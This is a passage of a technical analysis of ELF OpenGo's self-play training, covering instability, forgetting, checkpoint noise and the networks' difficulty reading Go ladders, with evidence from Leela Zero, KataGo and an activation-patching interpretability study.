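Tian and colleagues suggest that a lack of variety in self-play may have caused the instability at a learning rate of 0.00001. The replay buffer held 500,000 games and gained about 13 per minibatch, so a game stayed there for about 38,000 minibatches, or 38 checkpoints. Those checkpoints could differ a lot at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.00001 each step is a thousand times smaller for the same error signal, so 38 consecutive checkpoints may play almost the same way.

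The buffer would then contain many games with similar openings and similar mistakes. The network could fit these games closely and get worse at positions that rarely appear in them. Tian and colleagues propose a larger buffer for low learning rates but report no test of it. They also mention that the network may have reached its limit, which would explain the lack of improvement but not the swings.

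This explanation is plausible for the extension, but it doesn't account for the decline between 300,000 and 400,000 minibatches. The learning rate was at its highest then, and the games in the buffer should have come from relatively different networks. If similar games were the main problem throughout, the first stage should have been the most stable.

### Forgetting old skills

A neural network can lose a skill when training no longer exercises it. If ELF OpenGo stops reaching a certain kind of position, the last examples leave the buffer after about 38,000 minibatches. Later updates change the same weights to improve play in other positions and may damage what the network had learned. The decline in the Nash ratings lasted 100,000 minibatches, long enough to replace the buffer more than twice, so forgetting had time to occur.

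Braun describes something similar in an earlier version of his chess program. To keep very long endings from dominating the training data, he excluded the late parts of games and gave those moves less search. The program then often failed to win from winning positions, and between 27% and 32% of games reached the maximum length in the worst period. For these unfinished games, the training system used an estimate from a shallow search instead of a result. The poor estimates made the network worse, which led to more unfinished games.

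The program recovered its ability to convert winning positions after Braun restored the endgames with full search, but he changed several other settings around the same time and doesn't credit any single change. The case shows how a gap in self-play data can reinforce itself. It's weaker evidence about ELF OpenGo, where nobody deliberately removed part of the game and the gap would have to come from the program's own choice of moves.

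### Cycling between strategies

A network trained on games between recent checkpoints may learn to exploit weaknesses particular to those checkpoints. Its successors then adapt, and a later network may become vulnerable again to a strategy that an earlier one used. Each network could therefore beat the one before it without any gain in overall strength.

Such cycles do occur among Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues compare Zen with two versions of AlphaGo, one using the value network and the other the policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to a larger group of eight programs predict the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. However, the three programs choose moves in very different ways, while checkpoints from one run share a design and most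 of their training, so cycles between checkpoints may be much weaker, if they exist.

Forgetting and cycling should produce different patterns in tournament results. A network that has forgotten something important should do worse against most opponents, including its predecessor. In a pure cycle like the one between A, B and C, the Nash ratings stay equal. The decline after 300,000 minibatches fits neither pattern well, because the Nash ratings fell but summed Elo didn't. It could have come from the network getting better at beating its recent versions while losing skills that matter against others, or from a few unlucky matches.

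There is a direct test for cycles. For any three networks i, j and k, Elo ratings can reproduce the results only if

ln(p_ij / p_ji) + ln(p_jk / p_kj) + ln(p_ki / p_ik) = 0

In the 70% cycle, the sum is 2.54. Facebook's Nash tournament of about 30 checkpoints would have included 435 pairings, enough to apply this test to more than 4,000 sets of three checkpoints, but the paper reports only the resulting ratings.

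### Late checkpoints in a 2026 chess run

Braun's chess experiment from September 2026 gives match scores for late checkpoints, which the ELF OpenGo paper doesn't. The program trained for 2.5 days on eight GPUs, and its network has 6.32 million parameters. Braun compared three late checkpoints in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, with each checkpoint playing 50 openings once as White and once as Black. Stockfish had a stronger setting in the matches at 400 rollouts than in those at 64.

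Braun prints no error margins for these matches. The 95% margins below follow from the wins, draws and losses, treating the games as independent.

| Checkpoint | Rollouts per move | Wins, draws, losses | Elo | 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 64 | 18, 26, 56 | 2,331 | ±61 |
| 960 | 64 | 16, 31, 53 | 2,335 | ±59 |
| 1020 | 64 | 16, 34, 50 | 2,347 | ±57 |
| 900 | 400 | 31, 41, 28 | 2,710 | ±52 |
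| 960 | 400 | 33, 38, 29 | 2,714 | ±54 |
| 1020 | 400 | 26, 36, 38 | 2,658 | ±55 |

At 400 rollouts, checkpoint 1020 appears to be 56 points weaker than checkpoint 960, but the margin of error is about 77 points, so the drop could easily be chance. At 64 rollouts, checkpoint 1020 has the highest rating of the three, but its 16-point gain over checkpoint 900 has a margin of error of about 84 points. These matches can't show whether the program improved, declined or stayed the same.

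Braun also reports 28 successive ratings from a late continuation of training, collected over 9.2 hours at 64 rollouts per move. The first 14 average 2,373.7 and the last 14 average 2,376.7. If each rating was about as noisy as those from the 100-game matches, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 22 points. This is good evidence that strength had levelled off, because averaging removes much of the noise. The averages could still hide real swings from one checkpoint to the next.

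The chess results show that apparent drops of more than 50 Elo points can arise by chance in matches of this length. If Facebook used about 100 games per match, many of the ups and downs in ELF OpenGo's curves may be noise. The chess results don't prove that they are, since the game, network and training method all differ.

### Rematches that could separate the explanations

Because Facebook released both the checkpoints and the prototype, anyone with a few GPUs could measure the noise directly. For example, 20 neighbouring checkpoints around 1.29 million minibatches could each play 400 games against the prototype. If all had the same true win rate of about 60%, their measured win rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. A standard deviation of 5 points would mean that real differences in strength account for most of the variation.

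These 8,000 games would also give a new estimate of the final model's strength, unaffected by any luck in its selection. Tian and colleagues report that one GPU plays roughly one move per second at 1,600 rollouts. At 200 moves per game, the experiment would take about 19 days on one GPU, or less than a day on 20.

Tian and colleagues warn against starting 1,000 games and counting only the first 400 to finish, because this favours short games. Testers should fix the number of games in advance and count every one. Varied starting positions, like Braun's 50 openings, would limit the effect of opening traps.

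A second tournament could include more closely spaced checkpoints between 250,000 and 450,000 minibatches, along with several from late in the run. If the decline disappears, chance in the original tournament probably caused it. If the checkpoints near 350,000 lose to both their predecessors and the late checkpoints, they had become weaker in general. If they beat their predecessors but do worse than them against the late checkpoints, they had specialized. With 400 games per pairing, the test for cycles would detect a cycle of three networks in which each beats the next about 53% of the time, if the researchers chose the three in advance.

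Rematches can't show whether another training run would behave the same way. Tian and colleagues analysed one main run, and a repeat from different random weights might decline at another point or not at all. The lower learning rates also came only later in training, so their effects are mixed up with those of a stronger network and different games. They may have made training more stable while something else in the later stages made it less so.

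Separating these effects would require new training runs. Researchers could restart several times from the released checkpoint at 500,000 minibatches, keeping the learning rate at 0.01 in some runs and lowering it to 0.001 in others. Further runs could use a larger replay buffer. At the main run's pace, training each one for 100,000 minibatches would take about a day on 2,000 GPUs, plus the time to refill the buffer.

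## What the network learned early, and its results on 100 ladders

Win rates and ratings reduce a network's play to one number, so Tian and colleagues also examined the main run's moves in particular positions to see which skills the network learned and when. They compared its moves with those of professionals, looked at different parts of the game separately, and tested it on a fixed set of ladders.

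### Agreement with professional moves

The team randomly selected 1,000 professional games played between 2011 and 2015 from GoGoD, a database of Go games. It calculated the match rate, the share of positions in which the network predicted the professional's move. The match rate rose quickly to about 46% at around 125,000 minibatches and then levelled off.

That was 8% of the way through the main run. The network didn't match the prototype until about 1 million minibatches, so most of its later improvement came without it getting better at predicting professional moves. Sampling error can't explain the plateau, because at 200 moves per game the sample would contain about 200,000 positions, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.1 percentage points.

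The network can keep changing its moves while its match rate stays flat. If it began to match the professional move in 3% of positions and stopped matching it in another 3%, the rate would stay at 46%. Some professional moves are mistakes, and an improving network should stop choosing them.

Silver and colleagues had already found that the network that better predicts human moves is not always the stronger player. They trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design on human games, and it correctly predicted 60.4% of the moves in a test set from KGS, an online Go server. The self-play network predicted human moves less accurately, but it beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The 60.4% and ELF OpenGo's 46% come from different collections of games, so they can't be compared precisely.

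In its blog post on the retrained program, Facebook AI Research (2019) takes the plateau as further evidence that even the best professionals often play suboptimal moves. The match rate is weak evidence for this because many positions, especially in the opening, offer several moves of about equal value, so two perfect players could often disagree. The post also describes a more direct measure. The team ran ELF OpenGo on 87,000 professional games from 1700 to 2018 and recorded the largest drop in the predicted chance of winning in each game. A large drop indicates a mistake if the program's estimate is right.

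The match rate also barely reflects how well a network handles ladders. If each 200-move game contains one decision that depends on a ladder, getting all of those decisions wrong lowers the match rate by only half a percentage point.

### Which part of the game came first

Tian and colleagues expected the network to learn the endgame before the opening. At the start of training, the network's estimates are random, so the search gets reliable information only from rollouts that reach the end of a game, where the real score is available.

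Early in a game there are about 360 legal moves. If the search spread its 1,600 rollouts evenly, each move would get four or five, and no rollout would come close to the end of the game. With only ten legal moves left, there are at most 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 sequences of three moves, few enough for the search to examine them all. The network should therefore learn good final moves first. Once its estimates for those positions are reliable, the search can use them to judge slightly earlier positions, and the network should learn progressively earlier moves, back to the opening.

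The team checked this over the first 500,000 minibatches by measuring how often self-play moves matched the prototype's predictions and how often the new network's predictions matched professionals' moves. They measured both separately for moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180.

Moves 1–60 lagged behind in both comparisons, as the team had expected. But the other two groups improved at almost the same rate. If knowledge had spread backward from the end of the game, as hypothesized, moves 121–180 should have improved clearly before moves 61–120. Only the pace of improvement can be compared across the groups, because early positions offer more reasonable choices and the match rates settle at different levels.

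Even the lag in the opening may have another cause. Tian and colleagues traced it to overfitting near the start of training, from which the network later recovered. This was probably the same problem that caused the early dip in the value loss. The network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the replay buffer filled with short, similar games. ELF OpenGo corrects for this by drawing equal numbers of Black wins and White wins from the buffer.

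The comparisons also left out the last few moves of many games, which matter most to the hypothesis because the search can reach the real score there. Tian and colleagues call moves 121–180 the endgame, but many games last more than 200 moves. An advantage in those final moves early in training wouldn't show up in any of the three groups.

The backward order is typical of tabular reinforcement learning, in which a program stores a separate value for every position and information about the result passes from each position to the ones before it. ELF OpenGo's training could weaken this effect because it labels every position in a finished game with the final result, from the first move on, and because an update based on one position also changes the network's output for others. Tian and colleagues suggest that the network's design lets it learn easy situations quickly at any stage of the game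 and then focus its learning on difficult ones, but they report no experiment that tests this.

Facebook AI Research's blog post says ELF OpenGo learned in the opposite direction from humans, focusing more on the late stages of a game than on the opening or the middle. But the paper calls this trend weak and reports almost no difference between moves 61–120 and moves 121–180. The post also warns that a program that concentrates too much on final outcomes could fail or be exploited. That may be true, but match rates provide no evidence for it.

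### AlphaGo Zero's late start with ladders

If the network learns easy situations first, ladders are an exception, at least by human standards. In 2017, Silver and colleagues listed many Go concepts that AlphaGo Zero discovered during training, including the opening, life and death, capturing races and the endgame. They noted with surprise that ladders "were only understood by AlphaGo Zero much later in training".

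The paper doesn't say exactly when the program learned ladders, and it describes no ladder test. It does give a rough timeline for other skills, based on sample games from the three-day run. After 3 hours the program concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had a basic grasp of life and death, influence and territory, and after 70 hours its games were balanced and complex.

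When members of the Computer-go mailing list discussed the announcement by Silver and Hassabis in October 2017, Brian Sheppard wondered whether the program learned ladders late because of how it represents the board. Another member doubted that ladders matter much in self-play, because the result is practically a coin toss when neither side can read one. The same member added that ladders, unlike almost every other feature of Go, depend on distant stones. A poster in *Leela Zero Stuck*, a forum thread about the volunteer-built program, likewise argues that ladders pose no danger to a program whose opponent can't read them either.

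In an online question-and-answer session about the paper, Silver said that early in training, AlphaGo Zero sometimes played ladders out across the whole board, even when it already played the rest of the game with some sophistication. He added that the fully trained program read all meaningful ladders correctly in the games that DeepMind had analysed.

This conflicts with Facebook AI Research's statement that ELF OpenGo, "like AlphaZero", never fully masters ladders. DeepMind's paper and Silver's answer support only the claim that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late. Facebook's team may have had other evidence about AlphaZero, but the blog post cites none.

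Silver's answer doesn't prove that AlphaGo Zero had mastered ladders, either. He doesn't say how many games DeepMind analysed or what made a ladder meaningful. A program that avoids ladders could play many games without revealing a weakness, so a fair comparison with ELF OpenGo would have to test both on the same positions. AlphaGo Zero may also have been better at ladders. DeepMind's longer run used a 40-block network and 3.1 million minibatches, about twice as many blocks and minibatches as ELF OpenGo's main run.

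### How the ladder test worked

Tian and colleagues built a test that they could repeat throughout training:

1. They collected 100 games containing ladders from CGOS, the server for Go programs, where they had been running the prototype.
2. From each game they took what they call the decisive position related to the ladder.
3. They rotated and reflected each position to make eight versions, for a total of 800.
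4. They measured how often checkpoints from the main run chose a mistaken move in these positions, first with 1,600 rollouts per move and then with 6,400.

The smaller search is the same size as the one in self-play, so it tests the program roughly as it played during training. The larger search tests whether more computation can make up for what the network hasn't learned.

The paper shows a ladder in which ELF OpenGo, playing Black, wrongly evaluated playing out the sequence as advantageous. In game 4 against the professionals, the prototype made the opposite error, running from a ladder that worked. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 positions test each kind of error.

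The paper also doesn't define a mistake precisely. The team may have counted only particular moves as mistakes, such as running from a hopeless ladder, or every move except the best one. Under the first rule, a network could score well by playing a mediocre move elsewhere, even if it couldn't predict who would win the ladder.

### Progress, setbacks and remaining errors

The mistake rate fluctuated widely over the main run. Ladder play generally improved while the learning rate stayed constant. It got worse after the learning rate cuts at 500,000 and 1 million minibatches, but recovered each time. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts generally reduced mistakes, but late in training the program still made them at both settings.

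Tian and colleagues plot the mistake rates as curves without printing the values. The text doesn't give the final model's mistake rate or the size of the setback after each cut, so it's hard to say how serious the problem was. The paper's description would fit a final rate of 3%, which would suggest persistent trouble with a few positions, or one of 30%, which would mean a general inability to read ladders.

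The setbacks matter because the paper reports no matching drop in overall strength after the cuts. Win rates against the prototypes swung a lot but kept trending upward. A program can apparently get better at winning while getting worse at ladders, so a rising rating doesn't guarantee that every skill is intact. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero learned smoothly, without oscillations or catastrophic forgetting, but their evidence is a curve of Elo ratings, which might not show temporary losses in a narrow skill.

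The fluctuation may not be peculiar to ELF OpenGo. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a Go player called MikeKyle asked how self-play might affect the way a program handles ladders. In reply, a contributor called moha recalled a period when Leela Zero's preference for ladders swung back and forth. He thought this probably depended on whether each network's training games contained more successful or more failed ladders. This is one person's recollection, with no measurements, but Leela Zero's volunteers used different code and hardware from ELF OpenGo's.

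The lower learning rate may not have caused the setbacks by itself. Facebook's team stopped and restarted the training system each time it cut the rate, and the paper doesn't say whether the replay buffer kept its games. According to the appendix, training can begin once each of the buffer's 50 queues holds 200 games. If the restarts emptied the buffer, the network could have resumed training with as few as 10,000 games instead of 500,000. Few of those games would have contained an important ladder, and the network could have overfitted to them. Restarting the training without changing the learning rate, or changing the rate without a restart, would separate the two causes.

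There were also only two cuts, both in the same run. Given the wide swings at other times, the setbacks after the cuts could be a coincidence, although this is less likely because the same decline and recovery followed both.

### How much information 800 positions contain

The eight versions of a position pose the same problem, because the rules of Go treat all directions alike. The ladder has the same length in each version and the same ladder breaker decides it, so a player who understood the ladder would get all eight right.

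The extra versions are still useful, because a neural network doesn't automatically treat a position and its mirror image alike. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero on rotated and reflected positions, and picked a random orientation each time the search evaluated a position. If ELF OpenGo solved a ladder running toward the upper right but failed when the same ladder ran toward the lower left, it would have learned something about particular arrangements rather than a general rule. The ELF OpenGo paper doesn't report results by orientation.

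How much the copies add depends on how closely their results agree. If ρ is the correlation between results for two versions of the same ladder, the 800 positions carry as much information as n independent ones, where

n = 800 / (1 + 7ρ)

The table shows what this means for a network with a mistake rate of 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Correlation between versions | Equivalent number of independent positions | Standard error of the mistake rate |
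| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 800 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 178 | 3.0 percentage points |
| 1 | 100 | 4.0 percentage points |

The true correlation is probably well above zero, so treating the test as 800 separate ladders would make the results look too precise.

These errors apply to conclusions about ladders in general. The test is well suited to tracking changes during training because every checkpoint faced the same positions. If the mistake rate rose between two checkpoints, either the network had changed or the search had varied by chance. Parallel search threads can examine moves in a slightly different order each time, so the same network may choose different moves in two runs. The paper doesn't mention repeated runs that would measure this variation.

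A change in the number of failures on these positions is stronger evidence of a change in general ladder skill when few results changed in the opposite direction. Suppose one checkpoint fails 20 of the 100 original ladders and a later one fails 30. If the later checkpoint fails 12 ladders that the earlier one solved, and solves 2 that the earlier one failed, the increase of 10 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 points. That would be good evidence of a general decline. If it instead newly fails 25 and newly solves 15, the margin is about ±12 points, and the increase could be due to chance. The second case would still be interesting, because the network's answers to 40 of the ladders would have changed.

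Facebook's public releases make it possible to check whether the same ladders kept causing trouble and how quickly play worsened after the cuts, by recording each checkpoint's answers on a set of test positions. At ELF OpenGo's self-play speed, one GPU could test a checkpoint on 800 positions, with 1,600 rollouts per position, in about 13 minutes. Testing all 1,500 checkpoints would take about two weeks.

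### Where the ladders came from

All 100 positions come from games on a server where the prototype was playing, so they reflect how the prototype and the programs it met there played. Ladders that the prototype avoided at an early stage would rarely appear, even if the new network would fail to avoid them.

The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the 100 games, except that each contained a ladder. A footnote calls the scenarios difficult, which suggests that the team didn't use every ladder it found. If the team picked positions that the prototype had misplayed, the mistake rate would be much higher than in ordinary games. Choosing them this way could also make the new network look better than the prototype on these ladders. Some of the prototype's mistakes would have come from its own weaknesses or from chance variation in its search, and another network wouldn't necessarily repeat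 them.

ELF OpenGo didn't fully master these ladders by the team's own standard. Tian and colleagues don't report how the prototype, another Go program or human players performed on the set, so the test doesn't measure the gap between the program and people. The team describes ladders as easy for human beginners to understand after a few examples, but a beginner might also fail some of these positions, especially if several ladders interact or if escaping the ladder is worth less than a move elsewhere.

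The test also has no comparison set of positions without ladders. Overall strength varied between checkpoints, so skill at other tactics may have fluctuated just as much. Scoring a hundred capturing races or life-and-death problems in the same way would have shown whether skill at ladders was unusually unstable.

### From mistaken moves to lost games

A mistake rate on selected ladders isn't the rate at which the program loses games because of ladders. The share of games that ladder mistakes turn from wins into losses is roughly

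(share of games with a critical ladder) × (chance of a mistake) × (chance that the mistake loses a game the program would have won)

The test provides information only about the middle term. If the team had reported how many games it searched to find the 100 ladders, readers could at least have estimated how often such positions arise on the server.

Suppose, for illustration, that one game in ten contains a critical ladder, the program gets 20% of them wrong, and half of those mistakes turn a win into a loss. The program would then lose an extra 1% of its games. Between evenly matched players, this is a difference of about 7 Elo points, far too small to notice in a 400-game match. If an opponent could force a critical ladder in every game, the program would lose an extra 10%. A skill that fluctuates throughout training can therefore have little effect on ratings and still leave an opening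 for an opponent who knows about it.

The chance that a mistake loses the game depends heavily on the opponent. The prototype could make its apparent ladder mistake against a professional and still win, but losing several stones to a program of equal strength could decide the game.

The ladder test is also limited evidence about the match against the professionals, because its searches were smaller. In most of the match games, the prototype used more than 12 times as many rollouts per move as the larger search in the test. The extra rollouts probably reduced ladder mistakes further, but Tian and colleagues report no ladder results for searches that large.

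## Why ladders are hard for these networks

The Facebook team offers two explanations for ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders. The search may be unlikely to find every correct move in a long sequence, and the network may memorize particular ladders instead of learning how ladders work. The team did not test either explanation experimentally, but later work on Leela Zero and KataGo provides evidence about both.

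### Sixty correct moves in a row

In its blog post, Facebook AI Research points out that tree search is probabilistic, so even if each correct move has a high probability, the chance of picking all of them in a long sequence is low. The post gives no numbers, but if the search finds each correct move independently with probability p, it finds a sequence of 60 moves, about the length of a ladder that crosses the whole board, with probability p⁶⁰. This is about 5% when p is 0.95 and 55% when p is 0.99.

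This calculation applies to a program that gets a single attempt, but Monte Carlo tree search makes many and keeps the results. If a rollout goes wrong at move 20, the next one can follow the same first 19 moves and then try something else.

A more useful number is how many rollouts the search needs before one of them reaches the end of the ladder. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* notes that when all moves have the same average value, the search divides its rollouts roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Suppose that every rollout enters the ladder, and that a share p of those continuing from each position take the correct move. The first visit to a position only evaluates it and goes no further. The number of rollouts needed for a 60-move ladder is then

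N = 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p⁶⁰

| Probability of each correct move | Chance of success in one attempt | Rollouts needed to reach the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 55% | 84 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 415 |
| 0.90 | 0.2% | 5,600 |
| 0.85 | 0.006% | 114,000 |

At 0.95, the search reaches the end of the ladder well within ELF OpenGo's usual 1,600 rollouts. At 0.90, it fails with 1,600 but succeeds with 6,400, the larger setting in Facebook's ladder test. At 0.85, even 80,000 rollouts per move, the number used in the match against professionals, aren't enough. A small drop in the policy's confidence can therefore prevent the search from reaching the end of a long ladder. This would fit the test results, in which more rollouts reduced the mistakes without eliminating them.

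The real search can need fewer or more rollouts than this model predicts. When a wrong move loses stones at once, its value drops and the search stops exploring it, so reading the ladder takes fewer rollouts than the table suggests. When the network gives the wrong value to a position halfway along, the search may abandon the ladder there and never reach the end. Even when a rollout does reach the end and finds the capture, its value is only one of the hundreds that the search averages, so later rollouts have to confirm it before the average at the start of the ladder changes.

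The search explanation is therefore incomplete. Tree search can read a long ladder if the policy consistently assigns high probability to the right moves and the value estimates don't lead the search to abandon the sequence early. Both conditions depend on what the network has learned.

### How far information travels in the network

Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias for ladders and instead memorize specific situations. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. In its post, Facebook AI Research says more specifically that each extra length of ladder probably requires extra training.

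A convolutional layer computes a new value for each point of the board from that point and the eight points around it. One layer can therefore move information by one point, including diagonally. Each block in ELF OpenGo contains two such layers, so information travels at most two points per block. A convolutional layer before the first block can move it one more point.

The opposite edges of a 19-by-19 board are 18 steps apart. A network with 5 blocks has a reach of 11 points, so its convolutional layers can't connect a ladder in one corner to a stone in the opposite corner. ELF OpenGo's 20 blocks have a reach of 41 points, more than twice the 18 needed, so limited reach doesn't prevent it from taking a distant ladder breaker into account.

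Even a small network has another way to connect distant points. After the last block, fully connected layers produce the policy and the value, and each of their outputs can depend on every point of the board. However, the policy's final layer only adds up weighted signals. It can raise the probability of a move in the lower left whenever a stone stands in the upper right, but it can't make that increase depend on whether there is a ladder between them. The value output has an extra layer that could combine the two facts, although it works from a single number per point.

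A 2023 interpretability study of Leela Zero's strongest network, which has 40 blocks, found that the policy's final layer mostly copies the score for each point to the move at that point. The exception is the pass move, whose score comes mainly from values stored along the top edge of the board. Because the layer barely mixes information between points, the blocks must already have combined the relevant information for ordinary moves.

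Convolution also helps the network with ladders, because a filter that detects one step of a ladder works on every part of the board. However, each layer has its own weights, so if a network followed a ladder by passing a signal along the diagonal, each stretch would need another layer that had learned to pass it on. This could explain why longer ladders would need more training, which Facebook AI Research suggests they do, though its post doesn't describe a mechanism.

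### Distant stones and repeated work

David Wu, KataGo's developer, also sees distance as the main difficulty for the network. The groups in a ladder are small, and networks count the liberties of small groups reliably, though they miscount large ring-shaped ones. According to Wu, the difficulty is in recognizing that stones far away on the diagonal, across empty space, could matter. He reports that networks still evaluate ladders very poorly before anyone has started to play them out.

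Training may be slow to fix this because a signal that travels only halfway to the ladder breaker doesn't help predict the outcome, so several layers have to improve together before the network's predictions get better. Most of the time, a distant stone has little effect on a local fight, and the network can do well by ignoring it.

Wu adds that a program's search can read a ladder correctly in one line of play and then misread the same ladder in the next. A person reads the ladder once, remembers the result, and reads it again only if a new stone might change it. The search has to start from scratch in each of dozens or hundreds of variations, because a stone added anywhere makes a new position with its own branch of the tree. Wu knew of no good way to carry the result over in programs of this type.

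If reading a ladder takes 415 rollouts, as in the counts above, a search of 1,600 rollouts can read it in about four variations, and a search of 80,000 in about 190. These estimates are generous because they leave no rollouts for anything else.

### Seven Leela Zero networks on four positions

In *How LZ reads out ladders* (2020), xela, an Australian 3-dan amateur, tested how policy, value and search interact. The test began with two corner positions in which White could start a ladder across the board. The ladder worked in one, but a black stone in the opposite corner broke it in the other. For each, xela tested White's choice of move and then Black's reply once White had started the ladder, which made four positions in all. Seven Leela Zero networks of different sizes and ages each analysed the four positions with 2,000 rollouts.

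The table shows the policy's probability for White's ladder move and what the network chose when the ladder was broken. The ladder breaker is 12 points from the move that starts the ladder. The reach column includes the convolutional layer before the first block.

| Network | Blocks | Reach in points | Probability if the ladder works | Probability if it is broken | Choice when broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
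| 45 | 5 | 11 | 28% | 29% | avoids it |
| 57 | 5 | 11 | 54% | 57% | avoids it |
| 91 | 6 | 13 | 53% | 54% | avoids it |
| 116 | 10 | 21 | 50% | 47% | starts it |
| 157 | 15 | 31 | 88% | 93% | starts it |
| 173 | 20 | 41 | 78% | 82% | starts it |
| 258 | 40 | 81 | 97% | 3% | avoids it |

Only the 40-block network's policy distinguishes a working ladder from a broken one. In the other six, the probability hardly changes, and in most of them it is slightly higher when the ladder is broken. The networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks reach far enough to take the distant stone into account, so limited reach can't explain why they fail to distinguish the two ladders.

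The smaller networks avoided the broken ladder with the help of search. Network 57 used 494 rollouts on the ladder, and a little over 500 in total, before its search favored another move. Network 116's search stopped following the ladder before it reached the ladder breaker. After White started the ladder, the network's policy gave Black's escape only 6%, and the search used 34 rollouts on it. Those rollouts followed the ladder for about 20 moves, to a position where the network still gave White a 79% chance of winning. The search then turned to other moves. Because the policy was sharp, the search dropped unpromising lines quickly, but the policy was not accurate enough to pick the right lines to drop.

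Network 45 passed this test partly by luck, because it also wrongly avoided starting the ladder when the ladder worked. At one point it read most of the way along the ladder, but then it spent its rollouts elsewhere. Even when Xela let it run for a million rollouts, it spent about 968,000 on the wrong move and 14,000 on the ladder.

The value estimate can be just as wrong about ladders. When network 91 had read a working ladder almost to the edge, it still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After White's next move, it gave White 100%. The estimate reflected the capture once it was on the board but not one move earlier, as one would expect if the network had learned what a finished ladder looks like but not where an unfinished one leads.

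Self-play may reinforce such errors. In the working ladder, networks 157 and 173 rightly gave Black's first escape move probabilities of only 1% and 5%. But once the search had played that move, continuing to run was often the policy's first choice. Xela suspects that the training games are biased, because a reasonably strong program runs from a ladder only if it can escape. Continuing is therefore correct in nearly every game where the running starts, and the network has few examples where it is disastrous.

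These informal tests use a single corner pattern and one run per network. The larger networks were also trained later and on more games, so size may not be the reason for network 258's success. In the same thread, Uberdude suggested that the 40-block network might have learned only that a black stone in the upper right is good for Black in a ladder from the lower left. He proposed moving that stone one point at a time to see whether the network's output changed exactly when the stone stopped breaking the ladder.

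Uberdude also recalled that Leela Zero networks from around number 157 tended to play as if ladders work, while ELF OpenGo tended to play as if they don't. The prototype's mistake in game 4 against the professionals fits his description, but the example in the ELF OpenGo paper doesn't, so the pattern he described is at best a tendency.

A strong policy can make the remaining errors harder to correct, because the search may rarely try the moves that would expose them. Dave Sigaty, a 6-dan amateur who posts as ez4u, added a ladder breaker to xela's position and analysed it with network 266. After 1.3 million rollouts, the search had tried Black's escape only three times. When Sigaty played the escape on the board, the search solved the ladder easily, and White's estimated win rate fell within about 2,000 rollouts.

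More rollouts help so little because the selection rule gives an untried move a bonus that grows only with the square root of the total number of rollouts. If the policy's probability for a good move is 100 times too low, the search needs 10,000 times as many rollouts to make up for it.

### A ladder-breaker signal inside Leela Zero

The 2023 study of Leela Zero looked for the part of the network that recognizes a ladder breaker. It examined the strongest network, which has 40 blocks, 256 channels and about 47 million weights. Each channel is a grid of 361 numbers, one for each point on the board, and each block reads and updates these numbers. The study ran the network without search, so any knowledge of the ladder had to come from a single pass through the layers.

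The experiment began with 50 pairs of boards on which Black could continue a ladder. The two boards in a pair were the same except that one contained a ladder breaker. The positions of the ladder and the breaker varied from pair to pair. On average, the policy gave the ladder move 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. (These are geometric means, because the study averaged the logarithms of the probabilities.)

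The study then used activation patching, a method for finding which internal values cause a result:

1. Run the network on the board with a ladder breaker and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the matching board without one, but replace some of the values with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the logarithm of the ladder move's probability falls, as a share of the full difference between the two boards.

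The share is 0% if the replaced values have nothing to do with the ladder breaker, and 100% if they carry all the relevant information.

Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the full effect, while the next most important channel produced 15.7%. Replacing channel 118 would reduce the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%, although it changes only 1,805 numbers and the board still has no ladder breaker. This is strong evidence that the channel affects the network's decision, because the experiment changed the channel directly instead of only observing that it differed between the boards.

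The signal appears very early, almost as soon as information about the ladder breaker can reach the ladder. In one of the study's examples, the breaker is so far away that this takes at least four blocks, and the channel's values for the two boards differ sharply by the fifth.

Channel 118 seems to register a relevant stone along the diagonal whether or not there is a ladder for that stone to break. When the researcher moved one of Black's stones to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely, but the channel stayed nearly the same. Other parts of the network must recognize the ladder and combine that with the channel's information about the stone.

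It's less clear how the network builds this signal. The study identified 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to it, but together they reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect. The signal is simple, but its calculation is spread across many parts of the network.

### Memorization or a narrow rule

The Leela Zero results show that the network has learned something it can reuse, which contradicts the strongest form of the memorization explanation. If the network had stored each ladder separately, one channel would be unlikely to account for most of the effect on boards where the ladder and its breaker stand in different places.

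The network's knowledge of ladders is still much narrower than a person's. The study analysed ladders running from the upper right to the lower left, and follow-up work found what appear to be separate signals for the other three directions, whereas a person would use one rule for all four.

The network's accuracy also depends on a ladder's length. The researcher used only two starting lengths because the network judged ladders that started shorter or longer much less accurately. Players rarely play out ladders in real games, so long ones are probably rare in the training data. The drop in accuracy fits Facebook AI Research's view that the network has to learn different lengths separately, although the researcher gives no figures for it.

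Leela Zero probably learned a few local rules that cover the ladders it met most often. Tian and colleagues are right that the network doesn't treat the ladder as one general pattern, but "memorizing specific situations" is too strong a description. Its results on common ladders could improve while it remains weak on unusual ones.

The study leaves Uberdude's question partly open. It varied the ladder breaker's position, which makes it less likely that the network relies on one particular corner stone. However, each pair compares a board with a ladder breaker to one without it. No pair compares a stone on the ladder's path with one just beside it, a distinction that decides many real ladders.

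The Leela Zero network also has twice as many blocks as ELF OpenGo's and comes from a different and much longer training process. In xela's test, the 40-block Leela Zero network clearly distinguished the two ladders, while the 20-block one showed no sign of doing so. ELF OpenGo's 20-block network may have had a weaker signal of this kind, or one that came and went during training, which would fit its unsteady ladder results. Repeating the patching experiment on the published checkpoints would show whether such a signal appeared and whether it faded after the learning rate cuts.

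### Does the network look ahead?

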